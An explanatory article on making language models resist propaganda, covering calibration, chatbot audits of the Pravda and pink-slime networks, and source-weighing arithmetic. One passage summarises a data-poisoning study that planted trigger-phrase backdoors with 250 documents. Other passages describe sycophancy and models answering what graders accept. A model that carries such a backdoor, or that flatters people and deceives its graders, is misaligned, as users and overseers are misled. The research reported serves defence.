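# Building truth-seeking language models for adversarial information environments

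## What a truth-seeking model is asked to do

A language model is a computer program that reads text and writes more of it. People ask these programs factual questions every day, and the answers depend on what other people have written. A truth-seeking language model works toward correct beliefs by weighing evidence, including evidence against its current beliefs. A "belief" here is the probability the model assigns to a statement, and the term doesn't imply that the model has an inner life.

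Weighing evidence is hard even when every writer is trying to be accurate. In an adversarial information environment, some writers, such as propaganda offices, fraudsters and companies that plant fake reviews, are trying to mislead their readers, who may include language models. Several groups have proposed models that would handle this by judging how much to trust each source and estimating which claims are probably true.

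### How a model comes to assert something

Developers build a model in stages. In the first, pretraining, they show it a very large amount of text and adjust its internal numbers so that it gets better at predicting the next token, which is a word or a piece of one. Its score depends only on how well its predictions match the text. If most web pages that mention the Great Wall of China and the Moon contain the false claim that the Wall is visible from the Moon, a model scores well by predicting that claim.

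Next, in post-training, developers give the model examples of good answers and then apply reinforcement learning, which makes outputs more likely when they earn a higher reward. On the 80,000 Hours podcast, Rob Wiblin describes the goal of this stage as producing the kinds of response that people are most likely to say they like. People often like correct answers, but they also like agreement, and a model that learns to supply agreement for its own sake is sycophantic. Developers can reward correctness directly in mathematics or coding, where a program can check the answer, but no such program exists for disputed claims in the news.

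Many systems add retrieval, in which the software fetches documents for the model to read as it answers. The model then draws on both these documents and what it learned in training. Researchers call a disagreement between the two a knowledge conflict.

Repetition has an effect at every one of these stages. During training, each appearance of a claim makes the model slightly more likely to reproduce it. In *Layer of Truth* (2025), researchers continued the pretraining of existing models on text that contained false statements, and varied how often the statements appeared. Probability moved from the correct answers to the incorrect ones while the models' uncertainty stayed about the same, so the models became confident in wrong answers. The false statements did not have to make up most of the data to have this effect.

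Something similar happens with documents that a model reads while answering. *Whose Facts Win?* (2026) studied models from the Gemma, Llama and OLMo families, which rank some kinds of source above others, and found that repeating a claim could upset the ranking. Telling the models to assess the credibility of the sources, and that "simple repetition of information should not influence your choice", weakened the bias toward repeated claims, but only the largest Llama model went back to ranking the sources consistently.

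Repetition can be good evidence for a claim, and most claims that appear everywhere, such as that Paris is the capital of France, are true. But it is poor evidence when the speakers copied the claim from each other instead of finding it out separately. *Copies Are Not Confirmations* (2026), a study of duplicated news stories, points to the newsroom's two-source rule, which counts independent sources rather than publications, so forty newspapers printing one agency's report still count as one source. Developers remove near-identical texts from training data, mainly to stop models memorising them, but a press release that forty journalists have each reworded can get past such a filter and look like forty confirmations.

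### Truthfulness, honesty and truth-seeking

An answer is truthful if it matches the world and honest if it matches what the model believes, even if that belief is mistaken. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) formalizes this distinction using M*, the actual environment, and Mᴬ, the agent's model of it. An answer y to a question about a variable Y is honest exactly when y is the most probable value of Y according to Mᴬ. Whether y is the real value depends on M*.

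Developers can often check an answer against the world, but they cannot directly look up what a model believes. Rewarding true answers is the natural plan, but it may not make a model honest. Suppose one agent reports its beliefs and another gives whatever answer it expects the graders to accept. As long as the graders know the truth, both agents give the same answers and earn the same reward. Their answers diverge on questions the graders cannot check, which are the ones where people most want an honest agent.

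Truth-seeking concerns how a model came to hold its beliefs. *Defining AI Truth-Seeking by What It Is Not*, a January 2026 post from Anthropic's AI Safety Fellows program, explains it with LatGPT, an imaginary chatbot trained on vast amounts of church text. In 1543, just after Copernicus has published his theory, someone asks LatGPT whether he is right that the Earth goes round the Sun.

In one version, LatGPT reasons that heliocentrism is probably correct but dishonestly answers that it is false, because the user is a clergyman who would be angry to hear otherwise. In another, it concludes that heliocentrism is false because it contradicts the Pope, and says so, which is honest but not truth-seeking. In the last version, LatGPT treats astronomical observation as more reliable than the Pope and answers that heliocentrism might be true, depending on how well the theory predicts future observations.

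The dishonest chatbot and the deferential one give the same wrong answer. Checking that answer against the facts would not reveal that the dishonest chatbot needs to say what it believes, while the deferential one needs to revise its belief. The truth-seeking answer, "might be true", can't be marked simply right or wrong. It was reasonable in 1543, and LatGPT reached it by ranking two sources and using that ranking to override the view it had learned from its training text.

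A model needs a standard for when to challenge its beliefs, because one that did so at every opportunity would stop believing the Earth is round after reading a single well-written pamphlet that denied it. The standard could be that beliefs must change toward the truth, but that requires a way to recognise truth, which the post concedes is hard to put into practice outside fields like mathematics. The post therefore describes truth-seeking by listing seven failures: concealing conceptual confusion, caring too much about acceptability, parroting common wisdom, confirmation bias, sycophancy that affects the reasoning itself, inconsistent beliefs, and claims too vague for any observation to refute.

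Researchers can measure some of these, such as confirmation bias, without knowing the right answers. A reasoner who follows the rules of probability cannot predict which way it will next change its mind. If a model starts with 70% confidence in a batch of claims and, after thinking them over, ends at 80% on average, it should have started at 80%. Regressing the changes in confidence on the starting levels will reveal the bias. But a model that never changes its mind also passes this test, so researchers must eventually check its beliefs against the facts.

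### Calibration and the Brier score

Evidence rarely settles a disputed claim outright, so a model that weighs it properly will usually arrive at a probability. A model is calibrated if its stated probabilities match how often the claims turn out to be true, so that 70% of the claims it gives a 70% probability are true. The Brier score is the average squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome (1 if the claim is true, 0 if it is false), so a lower score is better.

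Suppose an event happens 70% of the time. A forecaster who always says 0.7 scores, on average,

0.7 × (1 − 0.7)² + 0.3 × (0 − 0.7)² = 0.063 + 0.147 = 0.21.

A forecaster who always says 0.9 scores

0.7 × (1 − 0.9)² + 0.3 × (0 − 0.9)² = 0.007 + 0.243 = 0.25.

Answering 0.5 to every question earns the same score. The second forecaster knew which outcome was more likely but, because of overconfidence, scored no better than someone who didn't.

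More generally, if the true frequency is p and the forecaster reports q, the expected score is p(1 − p) + (q − p)². The forecaster cannot change the first term. The second is zero only when q equals p, so reporting any other number makes the expected score worse. Statisticians call a score with this property strictly proper, which is why developers can use the Brier score as a training reward.

Calibration alone does not make a model useful. Suppose that fifty of a hundred claims are true. A model that assigns each claim a probability of 0.5 is perfectly calibrated, but it doesn't help anyone tell which claims are true. Its Brier score is 0.25, where lower is better. A model that assigns 0.9 to fifty of the claims, of which 45 are true, and 0.1 to the rest, of which 5 are true, is also calibrated, but it scores 0.09 because it can tell likely claims from unlikely ones. On real questions,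 the models in the forecasting tests of *Defining AI Truth-Seeking by What It Is Not* scored between 0.20 and 0.27, compared with 0.15 for a crowd of human forecasters.

All of this arithmetic requires ground truth, an answer that someone has established independently of the model. Questions about elections and football matches eventually have one. When the question is which side shelled a hospital, there may never be any evidence except testimony, much of it from the two sides.

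### The main proposals

In *Truthful AI* (2021), Owain Evans and colleagues focused more on what AI systems say than on how the systems form beliefs. They proposed that AI should avoid "negligent falsehoods", meaning statements that are unacceptably likely to be false when the system could feasibly have known this. This standard doesn't require proof that a machine intended to deceive. Certification bodies would test systems before release, and adjudication bodies would rule on disputed statements afterwards.

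Evans and colleagues saw that political interests might capture these bodies. A commenter in the Effective Altruism Forum's collection of posts on *truthful ai* argued more harshly that "Ministries of Truth" would train models to follow a party line, and that their certificates would make people trust the result more. A reply noted that setting up many bodies instead of one raises the chance that some group captures at least one of them, so it is not an obvious cure.

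LawZero, where the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio is scientific director, is working on a design called Scientist AI. Its core is a predictor that takes a statement and a context and returns the probability that the statement is true. The predictor learns from text that mostly records who said what. In *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026) call this predictor "honest", meaning calibrated, fair and non-strategic, in that the consequences of an answer do not influence it. They acknowledge that an honest predictor can be wrong. They give requirements for the step that turns raw text into records of who said what, but not yet an algorithm.

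Elon Musk announced a plan for a "maximum truth-seeking AI" in April 2023, according to Built In's *Everything You Need to Know About xAI, the Company Behind Grok*, and the plan became the chatbot Grok. His company xAI has belonged to SpaceX since February 2026, according to SpaceX's *Amendment No. 2 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026). The SpaceX prospectus, quoted on the web page *Making Life Multiplanetary*, defines truth seeking as "the active, relentless pursuit of what is objectively true about reality", grounded in evidence, logic, empirical data and first-principles thinking. This definition is reasonable but hard to test a model against, because it leaves open what Grok should do when the evidence consists of people contradicting each other.

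*Gym-Like Environment for LM Truth-Seeking* introduces TruthSeekingGym, open-source software that accompanies the LatGPT post. It tests a model on forecasting, research analysis and debate questions, and scores the answers for accuracy where the truth is known and for properties such as consistency and confirmation bias where it is not. Developers can also use the scores as training rewards.

### Two jobs, and what an adversary does to them

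Under these proposals, a model has to judge sources and estimate whether claims are true. A source's reliability is how often its claims of a given kind turn out to be true. The model usually cannot observe that, so it makes a credibility judgement, which is an estimate of how far the source deserves belief before the truth is known. It then combines these judgements with everything else it has learned to estimate the probability that a claim is true. The two tasks depend on each other, because a source's record consists of claims that somebody has checked, and checking a claim usually means consulting more sources. Only evidence other than testimony, such as a measurement, a proof or the outcome of an event, removes this circular dependence.

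If ten witnesses each make a particular mistake 20% of the time, independently of one another, all ten will make it together about once in ten million cases, so asking more people helps when errors are independent. But if one person controls all ten accounts, they can all repeat the same falsehood, and consulting more of them makes things worse. In the 80,000 Hours interview, Bengio proposes that a model should look for the best explanation of why people say what they say. If many people call the Earth flat, a shared false belief explains that better than a flat Earth does, given everything else known about the planet. This approach works well when there is a lot of other evidence, as there is for the shape of the Earth, but it will work less well for a recent event that only three people saw.

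An adversary also chooses when to lie, so its past accuracy can be weak evidence that a particular claim is true. A broken thermometer's past errors are a fair guide to its future ones, because nobody chooses the days on which it is wrong. But an intelligence service that controls a newspaper can have it report the weather and football accurately for years so that readers will believe one false story.

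Outward signs of reliability can also mislead a model, because they are easy to fake. *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?* (2026) tested models on false claims and varied the apparent source. Models followed a claim far more often when it seemed to come from a credible outside source than when the user merely believed it, and they were especially likely to follow a claim presented as the official output of a lookup tool. They also followed the same claim from the same source more often when the source's stated accuracy on past questions was higher. Much of this is reasonable, since a source that is right 95% of the time deserves more weight than one that is right half the time. But the accuracy figure in these experiments was only a statement in the prompt, which anyone could write.

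Adversaries can see which tactics work and adapt. If developers teach a model to distrust breathless headlines, adversaries will write sober ones for their next false stories. A model can also fail in the opposite way, by learning to trust all claims less, including true ones. This blanket scepticism helps any adversary whose aim is to stop people believing an accurate report.

Bengio and colleagues handle part of this problem by assuming that nobody has adversarially curated the observations from which the predictor learns. Someone violates this condition by choosing which records exist, either by flooding the web with one kind of claim or by keeping another kind off it, and many people are trying to do both on the public web. A lie alone does not violate it, because "this newspaper claimed X" is a true record even when X is false.

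## How adversaries shape what a model reads

A developer chooses which web pages go into training data and which search tool a model uses, but other people write the pages, and some write with language models in mind. In January 2025 John Mark Dougan, an American fugitive who produces propaganda in Moscow, told a conference of Russian officials that by pushing Russian narratives "we can actually change worldwide AI". *A Well-funded Moscow-based Global ‘News’ Network has Infected Western Artificial Intelligence Tools* (Sadeghi and Blachez, 2025) quotes the remark and argues that this was already happening.

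Adversaries can reach a model through its pretraining data or through the pages it retrieves while answering. Their methods include flooding the web with copies of a claim, writing about topics that hardly anyone else covers, disguising a website as a news outlet, planting documents in training data, and placing pages where a chatbot's search will find them. One campaign often combines several of these. A patient adversary can also refine fabricated evidence until a particular model treats it as true.

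### Flooding the web: the Pravda network

The best-studied case of flooding the web with repeated material is the Pravda network, about 150 websites that translate and republish material from pro-Kremlin sources. According to Sadeghi and Blachez, it published 3.6 million articles in 2024. To resist it, a model has to detect that the sites repeat the same few sources and give their articles only as much weight as those sources deserve.

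Sadeghi and Blachez work for NewsGuard, a company that rates the reliability of news sites and sells the ratings. For their audit, they asked ten chatbots about 15 false stories that the Pravda network had spread between April 2022 and February 2025. The chatbots repeated the false stories in 33% of their answers. All ten did so at least sometimes, and seven cited Pravda articles as sources, according to the Ukrainian outlet United24 Media. Meduza (2025), a Russian news site in exile, reported that the articles had entered the chatbots' training data. The audit could not establish that, because a chatbot that links to a Pravda page may have fetched it while answering.

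Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs grooming or data voids?*, got a much lower figure. In April 2025 they put 13 yes-or-no questions to ChatGPT-4o, Copilot, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Grok-2, using four separate instances of each chatbot in each of two cities, and collected 416 answers. Only 21 answers (5%) confirmed a false claim, and 14 of those came from Gemini. All the questions came from known Kremlin disinformation, so it would hardly have been surprising if another 5% or so of the answers had confirmed a false claim.

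The choice of questions explains much of the gap. Three of the 13 questions concerned famous claims that mainstream outlets have debunked many times, such as whether NATO forces are fighting in Ukraine. Five concerned details that appeared only in Pravda stories, such as whether the Pentagon supervises 13 biological weapons laboratories in Armenia. The other five came from NewsGuard's report, including whether Ukraine's President Zelensky had banned Truth Social, Donald Trump's social network. Chatbots cited Pravda sites in none of the 96 answers about famous claims, 20 of the 160 answers about obscure details, and 14 of the 160 answers to NewsGuard's questions. An auditor who asks only about famous claims may therefore miss Pravda citations that questions about obscure stories would reveal.

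Obscurity can't fully explain the gap. Even if all 21 confirmations had been answers to NewsGuard's five questions, the failure rate on those questions would have been 13%, still far below 33%. The wording of the questions and the scoring also matter. The Independent's *Top AI chatbots are beginning to spew Russian propaganda, report warns* reports that in an earlier audit, NewsGuard asked about each false story in three ways: neutrally, as if the story were true, and as a "malign actor" who openly wanted disinformation. With equal numbers of each, a chatbot that wrote propaganda on request but made no other mistakes would fail a third of the test because it was too obedient, even if it held no false beliefs.

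Alyukov and colleagues make similar complaints about the 2025 audit. They write that it relied on obscure prompts designed to get past safety filters, and that it counted answers that repeated a false claim together with answers that flagged the claim as disinformation. NewsGuard did not publish its full set of prompts or its scoring rules, so outsiders can't determine how much each of these choices affected the results. The Harvard study is also limited because it used 13 questions and tested chatbots that are now old.

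Alyukov and colleagues conclude that chatbots cite Pravda because nothing better exists on some topics, and that there is little evidence of "grooming", meaning that Russia has changed the models through their training data. Their results support the first conclusion better than the second, because citations only show what a chatbot fetched. Measuring the effect of training would require testing the models with search switched off. The chatbots also described their sources poorly. Of the thirty answers that cited a Pravda site without endorsing the false claim, about ten presented the site as one side of "conflicting reports", and only one identified it as a source of disinformation.

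### Topics with little written about them

A data void is a topic that reliable sources barely cover. An adversary can fill one with a handful of pages, because those may be the only pages on the topic. *How to Manage Misinformation in Large Language Models* (Ferentinos, Tubiana and colleagues, 2026) describes groups that build authoritative-looking websites around obscure terms, or publish in bulk just after a news event.

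To resist this, a model needs to consider which outlets have not reported a claim. One of Alyukov and colleagues' questions was whether a Russian missile had killed NATO generals in the Ukrainian city of Sumy. If it had, reporters in a dozen countries would have written about it, so finding the story only on Pravda sites is evidence against it. Missing coverage is much weaker evidence when the claim concerns a minor official whom no foreign reporter would cover. In that case, the model should mostly keep its initial estimate and tell the user how weak the evidence is. Ferentinos and colleagues suggest flagging topics that only little-known sources discuss. This would catch many data voids, but also genuine local stories that larger outlets have not yet covered.

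A model's accuracy depends on the supply of good reporting as well as on its own skill. NPR's *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026) reports that Morgan Wack, who studies digital persuasion at the University of Zurich, found that AI tools give inaccurate information more often when questionable sources are plentiful and reliable ones are scarce. Wack and other researchers also found that fact-checking articles in the training data may greatly improve models' answers.

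Some languages are close to being data voids themselves. In *The World as Viewed by 136 Countries*, Li, Haider and colleagues (2026) searched FineWeb, a public collection of web pages for training models, for pages from state media. They counted both government-controlled outlets and independent public broadcasters such as the BBC as state media. These outlets accounted for between 0.2% and 0.6% of English pages, depending on the date of the crawl, but for 17.8% of Uyghur pages, 8.3% of Turkmen pages and 7.8% of Belarusian pages. Government-controlled outlets supplied more than half of the Uyghur state media pages, or about a tenth of all Uyghur pages in the collection.

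A high share of state media doesn't prove manipulation. State media also wrote 7.7% of the pages in Norwegian Nynorsk, all from an independent broadcaster. But a model learning about politics from Uyghur text has few other accounts to compare with the government's. Reading across languages can help. Mike Caulfield, a digital literacy expert at the University of Washington, Bothell, told NPR about conspiracy theories that had been debunked only in Turkish. A chatbot had found the debunking and summarised it in English.

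### Sites that pose as news outlets

In 2024 NewsGuard tested chatbots on false stories from 167 websites that John Mark Dougan had set up to look like local American newspapers. The chatbots repeated the stories in a third of their answers. A model that judges a source by its name and layout will mistake such a site for a real newspaper, so the model has to consider who runs the site and what else the site has published.

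Similar sites appeared in the 2026 US midterm elections, this time supporting American candidates. On 25 September, Politico magazine published a NewsGuard audit of them under the headline *‘Pink Slime’ Is Infecting AI Chatbots Ahead of the Midterms* (reproduced by SEJ, 2026). "Pink slime" is a nickname for partisan websites that pass themselves off as local news. NewsGuard collected 168 answers about elections from seven chatbots. According to Novaknown's *Election Chatbots Cited Partisan News Sites* (2026), 48.2% of the answers cited at least one such site, and only one answer identified a cited site as partisan. The two researchers who wrote the report, quoted in Slashdot's *Are AI Chatbots Spreading Misinformation to US Voters?* (2026), said voters were getting "partisan talking points in the guise of neutral news summaries".

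A month later NPR found a network of sites promoting Democratic candidates for the House of Representatives. ChatGPT cited the network in 19 answers, about half of those NPR collected, according to Bot Mutiny's *ChatGPT Cited Sites Posing as Local News, NPR Finds* (2026). When NPR asked which candidates in a Michigan district cared about affordability, ChatGPT put the Democrat Sean McCann first, for having the "Most detailed published affordability plan", and linked to the Kalamazoo Beacon. The Beacon describes itself as covering Kalamazoo and southwest Michigan, but all 16 stories it had published were about McCann.

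These figures count citations, not false statements, and McCann's plan may really have been the most detailed. The problem is that someone built a website to publicise one candidate's plan, and ChatGPT passed its content on as local news. NPR's reporters couldn't find out who ran the sites, so a model can't always use ownership to judge a site. But it could have detected that all 16 stories were about the same politician. Huo (2026) reported in *Websites pretending to be local news are boosting Democratic candidates* that Google's products avoided promoting the sites, which suggests that they can be filtered out.

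A false claim can also gain credibility by appearing in a trusted reference work. DFRLab's *Russia-linked Pravda network cited on Wikipedia, LLMs, and X* documents Wikipedia contributors citing Pravda sites. People and models then read the Kremlin's claims on a page with a good record. To resist this, a model has to trace a claim to its original publisher. DFRLab also found Pravda material in the answers of ChatGPT, Gemini and other chatbots. The chatbots did not mention the network's links to Russia, even when they cited reports that proved those links.

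### Pages that reach a model through search

Miyazaki and Thompson (2026) point out in *Inside AI's election news diet* that a model's training ends well before polling day. Anything current about an election therefore has to come from pages the model searches for and chooses. An adversary who gets a page into that small set can influence the answer without touching the training data. The model should allow for the possibility that somebody may have shaped its search results, and search again when they all come from one side.

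NPR and NewsGuard tested six chatbots with web access in July 2026. They took 15 false stories that China, Iran, Russia or their allies had begun spreading since December 2025, and wrote two questions about each, one neutral and one that assumed the story was true. For example, after Russia shelled a historic Ukrainian monastery, Kremlin-aligned outlets blamed Ukraine. When the researchers asked the chatbots why Ukraine had bombed the monastery, all six rejected the premise.

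Overall, the chatbots debunked the false stories about three-quarters of the time. NPR counted an answer as a debunking only if it opened with a correct reply, analysed the claim or its sources accurately, and reached the right conclusion. The remaining quarter includes muddled answers, so it can't be compared directly with the 5% in the Harvard study, which counted only answers that confirmed a false claim. In one muddled answer, Meta AI attributed a story about Ukrainian soldiers staying illegally in France to the magazine Le Point, when it actually came from a video impersonating the magazine. Meta AI didn't mention until its sixth paragraph that it could find no official confirmation.

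NPR also compared the chatbots with search engines, this time counting only complete failures to challenge a false story. A page of search results failed only if every relevant link repeated the falsehood uncritically. The chatbots failed less often than the search results. The AI-written summaries above the search results failed more often than the links below them, though they debunked most of the stories overall. Google's summaries did so most of the time, but Microsoft Bing's usually didn't. A Google spokesperson objected that the questions were rare and that many of the "failed" answers contained useful context.

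Bad sources may have caused some of the failures. Anthropic's chatbot Claude cited state-aligned sites more often when it failed to debunk a story than when it succeeded. But this comparison doesn't show that the sources caused the failures, because a story's obscurity could lead to both bad sources and a bad answer.

The test and the Harvard study share a more basic limitation, which is that they used only false stories. A chatbot that denied every story would do very well on the 13 yes-or-no questions and fairly well on NPR's. To distinguish good judgement from blanket scepticism, testers would have to include surprising claims that turned out to be true, some of them from Russian and Chinese state media.

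Li and colleagues asked four models, including GPT-4o, which country each of 251 disputed territories belongs to, and controlled which articles the models retrieved. In some runs, a question in Russian brought up only Russian state media, a question in Ukrainian only Ukrainian state media, and so on. The models' answers then depended heavily on the language of the question. The effect was strongest when the articles were in English and written for foreign readers.

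In other runs the models read articles from all the countries that claimed a territory. Their answers became more consistent across languages but agreed with Wikipedia less than in any other condition. Li and colleagues used Wikipedia as their standard of truth, which is debatable for disputed borders, and models that retrieved from Wikipedia unsurprisingly agreed with it more. Still, the result is a reason not to treat balance as a substitute for judgement. Combining two governments' propaganda doesn't produce the truth, and a model has to consider what each government gains from its claim.

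### Documents planted in training data

An adversary who wants a longer-lasting effect can plant documents in the model's training data. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, measured how many documents this takes. They trained 72 models from scratch, ranging from 600 million to 13 billion parameters (the internal numbers that training adjusts). They mixed 100, 250 or 500 planted documents into the training text, each designed to teach the model to write gibberish whenever its input contained a certain trigger phrase.

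The attack failed with 100 planted documents but worked with 250 on models of every size, even though the largest was trained on more than 20 times as much ordinary text as the smallest. Those 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the largest model's training text. Earlier researchers had assumed that an attacker must control a fixed percentage of the data, which would make bigger models harder to attack. In a second experiment, which taught a model to switch from English to German, the number of planted documents again mattered much more than their share of the data.

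This does not mean that 250 web pages can make a model believe something false, because the trigger phrase appears nowhere else in the training text and so nothing contradicts what the model learns about it. A false claim about Crimea has to compete with everything else written about Crimea. The experiment is probably a better guide to claims in a data void, which also face little competition, but the researchers didn't test those. Nor did they test whether the effect survives post-training, and further training on clean text slowly weakened the German one. *Layer of Truth* comes closer to testing whether training text can make a model believe something false, since it trained models on false statements and found that their answers changed.

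Better judgement of sources wouldn't protect a model from a hidden trigger, because the trigger sets off the behaviour without the model weighing any evidence. Developers have to guard against triggers instead, by filtering the training data and testing for such behaviour before release. Better judgement could help with ordinary propaganda in training data, because a model could in principle learn to recognise whose claims it is reading.

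In *State media control influences large language models*, Waight, Yang and colleagues (2026) compared the Chinese-language part of CulturaX, another public training collection, with about 730,000 articles that the Chinese state had either scripted or selected for a Communist Party study app. More than 3.1 million documents, or 1.64% of the Chinese text, shared long passages with these articles. Among documents that mentioned political leaders and institutions, the share ranged from 3% to 24%, depending on the keyword.

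Only 12% of the matching documents came from a known government or news website. The rest were elsewhere on the web, with no obvious sign to a reader that a government had written or chosen the words. Li and colleagues, who identified state media by web address, found that it made up 0.2% of Chinese pages. The two teams used different collections and definitions, but copying probably explains part of the difference between their results. A developer who blocks a list of state media sites would miss most of these copies, so a model needs to recognise the wording wherever it appears.

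Waight and colleagues then pretrained Llama 2, an older open model, further on articles that the state had scripted. After 6,400 articles, its answers in Chinese were more favourable to the Chinese government than the original model's almost 80% of the time. Training on other Chinese text had a similar but weaker effect. When asked whether China is an autocracy, the original model answered yes, while the model trained on scripted articles answered no and cited China's "people's democracy".

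Commercial models show a similar pattern. Waight and colleagues report that nine human judges found the Chinese answer more favourable to China than the English one in 75.3% of comparisons. Across 37 countries, models also described governments more favourably in the languages of countries with less press freedom. Neither comparison can isolate the effect of state media, since texts in two languages differ in many ways. All these experiments measure favourability, and a favourable answer can be accurate, so they are stronger evidence that state media can change a model's opinions than that it creates false beliefs.

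An Estonian test more directly measures what models have absorbed in training, because it allows no web search. The government-sponsored Estonian Language Institute released it in June 2026 and used it to rank dozens of models, according to Ars Technica's *These LLMs are the best at resisting Russian propaganda* (2026). With Propastop, a volunteer defence group, the institute picked 14 themes of Russian propaganda, including the status of Crimea and the annexation of the Baltic states during the Second World War. It tested the models in English, Estonian and Russian with neutral questions, questions containing false assumptions, and malicious requests for misinformation. A separate AI model, calibrated to match the judgements of Propastop's experts, scores how well each answer counters the propaganda.

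Using three languages lets developers check whether a model that rejects a false claim in English accepts it in Russian. But on themes that involve values as well as facts, such as the justifications for the war in Ukraine, the score partly reflects agreement with Propastop's experts. The malicious requests also test obedience, as NewsGuard's did.

Training data can also become skewed without an adversary planting anything. Li and colleagues found that government-controlled outlets supplied 39% of the English state media pages in 2013 and 93% in 2025. The share rose partly because the number of pages from controlled outlets more than doubled around 2016. It jumped again in late 2024, when pages from independent outlets fell several-fold, probably because publishers were blocking the programs that collect web pages. The figures depend on which outlets count as controlled. With the classifications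 from 2022, the share rises from 33% to 82%. Bengio and colleagues assume that nobody has adversarially curated the observations, but that assumption would not rule out skew caused by independent outlets withdrawing their own pages.

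## Rules for weighing testimony, with the arithmetic

Several professions have worked out rules for judging doubtful testimony. Proposals for truth-seeking models mostly involve teaching a model these rules and having it apply them to far more text than any person could read.

### Historians, intelligence analysts and fact-checkers

Historians call their rules for weighing testimony source criticism. They ask how close a writer was to the event, what the writer stood to gain, and whether two accounts that agree are independent. A general's dispatch may understate the army's losses because the general wants a promotion. The quartermaster's ration list for the following week is usually better evidence, since the quartermaster wrote it to feed the survivors. To test independence, historians look for shared mistakes. If two chroniclers garble a bishop's name in the same odd way, one probably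 copied the other, whereas two who get it right may each have known the bishop.

Intelligence services use a more formal scheme, known as the Admiralty code. The British Admiralty's Naval Intelligence Division developed it during the Second World War, and NATO still uses a version. An analyst gives each report a letter for the reliability of the source, from A (completely reliable) to E (unreliable), and a number for the credibility of the information, from 1 (confirmed by other sources) to 5 (improbable). F and 6 mean that the analyst can't judge. A report marked A3 is possibly true and comes from a completely reliable source. Separate grades allow for the fact that a reliable source can be wrong and an unreliable one can be right.

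Analysts struggle to grade a source's reliability separately from the information's credibility. They mostly assign matching pairs such as A1, B2 and C3, and seem to use the first grade as a cue to the second. A reader who then treats the two grades as independent evidence counts the source's reliability twice.

Readers also interpret the codes inconsistently. In the 1970s, researchers asked US Army captains which of two camps was more likely to be attacked, given, for example, an A3 report about one and a C1 report about the other. The captains also assigned a probability to each code. In a third of cases, their two sets of answers conflicted or left the order of the codes unclear. In a later experiment, analysts rated the same items twice and were less consistent when a code paired a high rating with a low one, as in A5. When Kelly, Budescu and colleagues (2025) tested the code on 74 Canadian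 and British intelligence analysts, only 62% said they were familiar with its scales.

When fact-checkers land on an unfamiliar site, they soon leave it to search for what others have written about it, a habit known as lateral reading. The Kalamazoo Beacon's description of itself as a local news outlet gave a visitor almost no useful information, because a real local paper would describe itself the same way. Lateral reading works less well on a site so new or obscure that nobody has written about it, and it can mislead if the site's owner wrote the reviews.

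### Likelihood ratios

None of these professions' rules specifies how much a given report should change anyone's mind. Probability theory does, if the reader can supply two numbers: how likely the source is to assert the claim if it is true, and how likely if it is false. The first divided by the second is the likelihood ratio. The reader multiplies it by the odds they gave the claim beforehand:

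odds after the report = odds before × likelihood ratio.

Suppose a claim starts with a probability of 0.2, or odds of 0.2 / 0.8 = 0.25. A source would assert it with probability 0.8 if it were true and 0.2 if it were false, so the likelihood ratio is 0.8 / 0.2 = 4. If the source asserts the claim, the new odds are 0.25 × 4 = 1, a probability of 0.5. When several sources assert the claim, the reader multiplies the odds by a ratio for each source, but the later ratios depend on who copied whom.

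| Who asserts the claim | Likelihood ratios | Resulting probability |
|---|---|---|
| One source | 4 | 0.50 |
| Three independent sources | 4, 4, 4 | 0.94 |
| One source and two that always copy it | 4, 1, 1 | 0.50 |
| One source and two that each copy it half the time | 4, 1.5, 1.5 | 0.69 |
| One source that would assert it either way | 1 | 0.20 |

The figure of 1.5 is the likelihood ratio for the second source, given that the first has already made the claim. Half the time, the second source copies the first and is certain to assert the claim. The other half, it judges for itself and asserts the claim with probability 0.8 if the claim is true and 0.2 if it is false. Its overall probability of asserting the claim is therefore 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.9 if the claim is true and 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.6 if it is false, and 0.9 / 0.6 = 1.5. The third source copies the first in the same way, so the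 final odds are 0.25 × 4 × 1.5 × 1.5 = 2.25.

The historians' questions all fit into this calculation. A witness who stood close to the event is less likely to assert something false by mistake. A witness with a motive to lie is more likely to assert the claim when it is false, and a propagandist who would assert it whatever had happened has a ratio of 1. Copying moves the later sources' ratios towards 1. Silence is also evidence. If the source in the example had covered the event without making the claim, the ratio would have been 0.2 / 0.8, or a quarter, and the probability would have fallen from 0.20 to about 0.06.

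Likelihood ratios can be large when a question has many possible answers. Suppose a source gives the right answer with probability A and otherwise picks at random among n wrong ones. It then gives any particular wrong answer with probability (1 − A)/n, so its testimony favours the answer it gives over any alternative by a factor of nA/(1 − A). For a source that is right only 60% of the time, that factor is 1.5 if there is one wrong answer and 15 if there are ten. Careless people rarely give the same wrong answer, so their agreement is strong evidence. Liars who have settled on a story in advance do give the same wrong answer, so a reader who assumes their errors are random will give their agreement too much weight.

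Language models follow these rules only loosely. *Whose Facts Win?* found that repetition alone can reverse their preferences between sources. They do discount hearsay somewhat. *Hearsay or Fact?* (Jhang, 2026) tested 15 model set-ups, and 13 changed their estimates less for something "someone said" than for the same sentence stated as fact.

### Estimating reliability and truth together

The example took 0.8 and 0.2 as given, but a reader of the web usually has to estimate them. Computer scientists who merge conflicting databases have the same problem, which they call truth discovery. *A Survey on Truth Discovery* (2015) defines the task as finding the true value for each item while also estimating a weight for each source, whereas simple voting treats every source equally.

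Yin, Han and Yu published an early algorithm, TruthFinder, in 2008. *Truth Discovery Algorithms* (2014) restates its formulas and the idea behind them, which is that a source that has mostly made true claims will probably make more of them. The core of the algorithm works like this:

1. Give every source the same starting trust, T.
2. Set each claim's confidence to 1 minus the product of (1 − T) over the sources that make it. This is the chance that at least one of them is right, if they err independently.
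3. Set each source's trust to the average confidence of its claims.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the numbers settle.

The full version also lets similar claims support each other and applies a dampening factor. The table below omits both and shows two rounds for an invented ferry accident, with every outlet starting at 0.5.

| Outlet | Port | Day | Cause | Trust after round 1 | Trust after round 2 |
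|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Riga | Monday | fire | 0.750 | 0.914 |
| B | Riga | Monday | not given | 0.875 | 0.996 |
| C | Riga | Monday | not given | 0.875 | 0.996 |
| D | Tallinn | Tuesday | collision | 0.500 | 0.500 |

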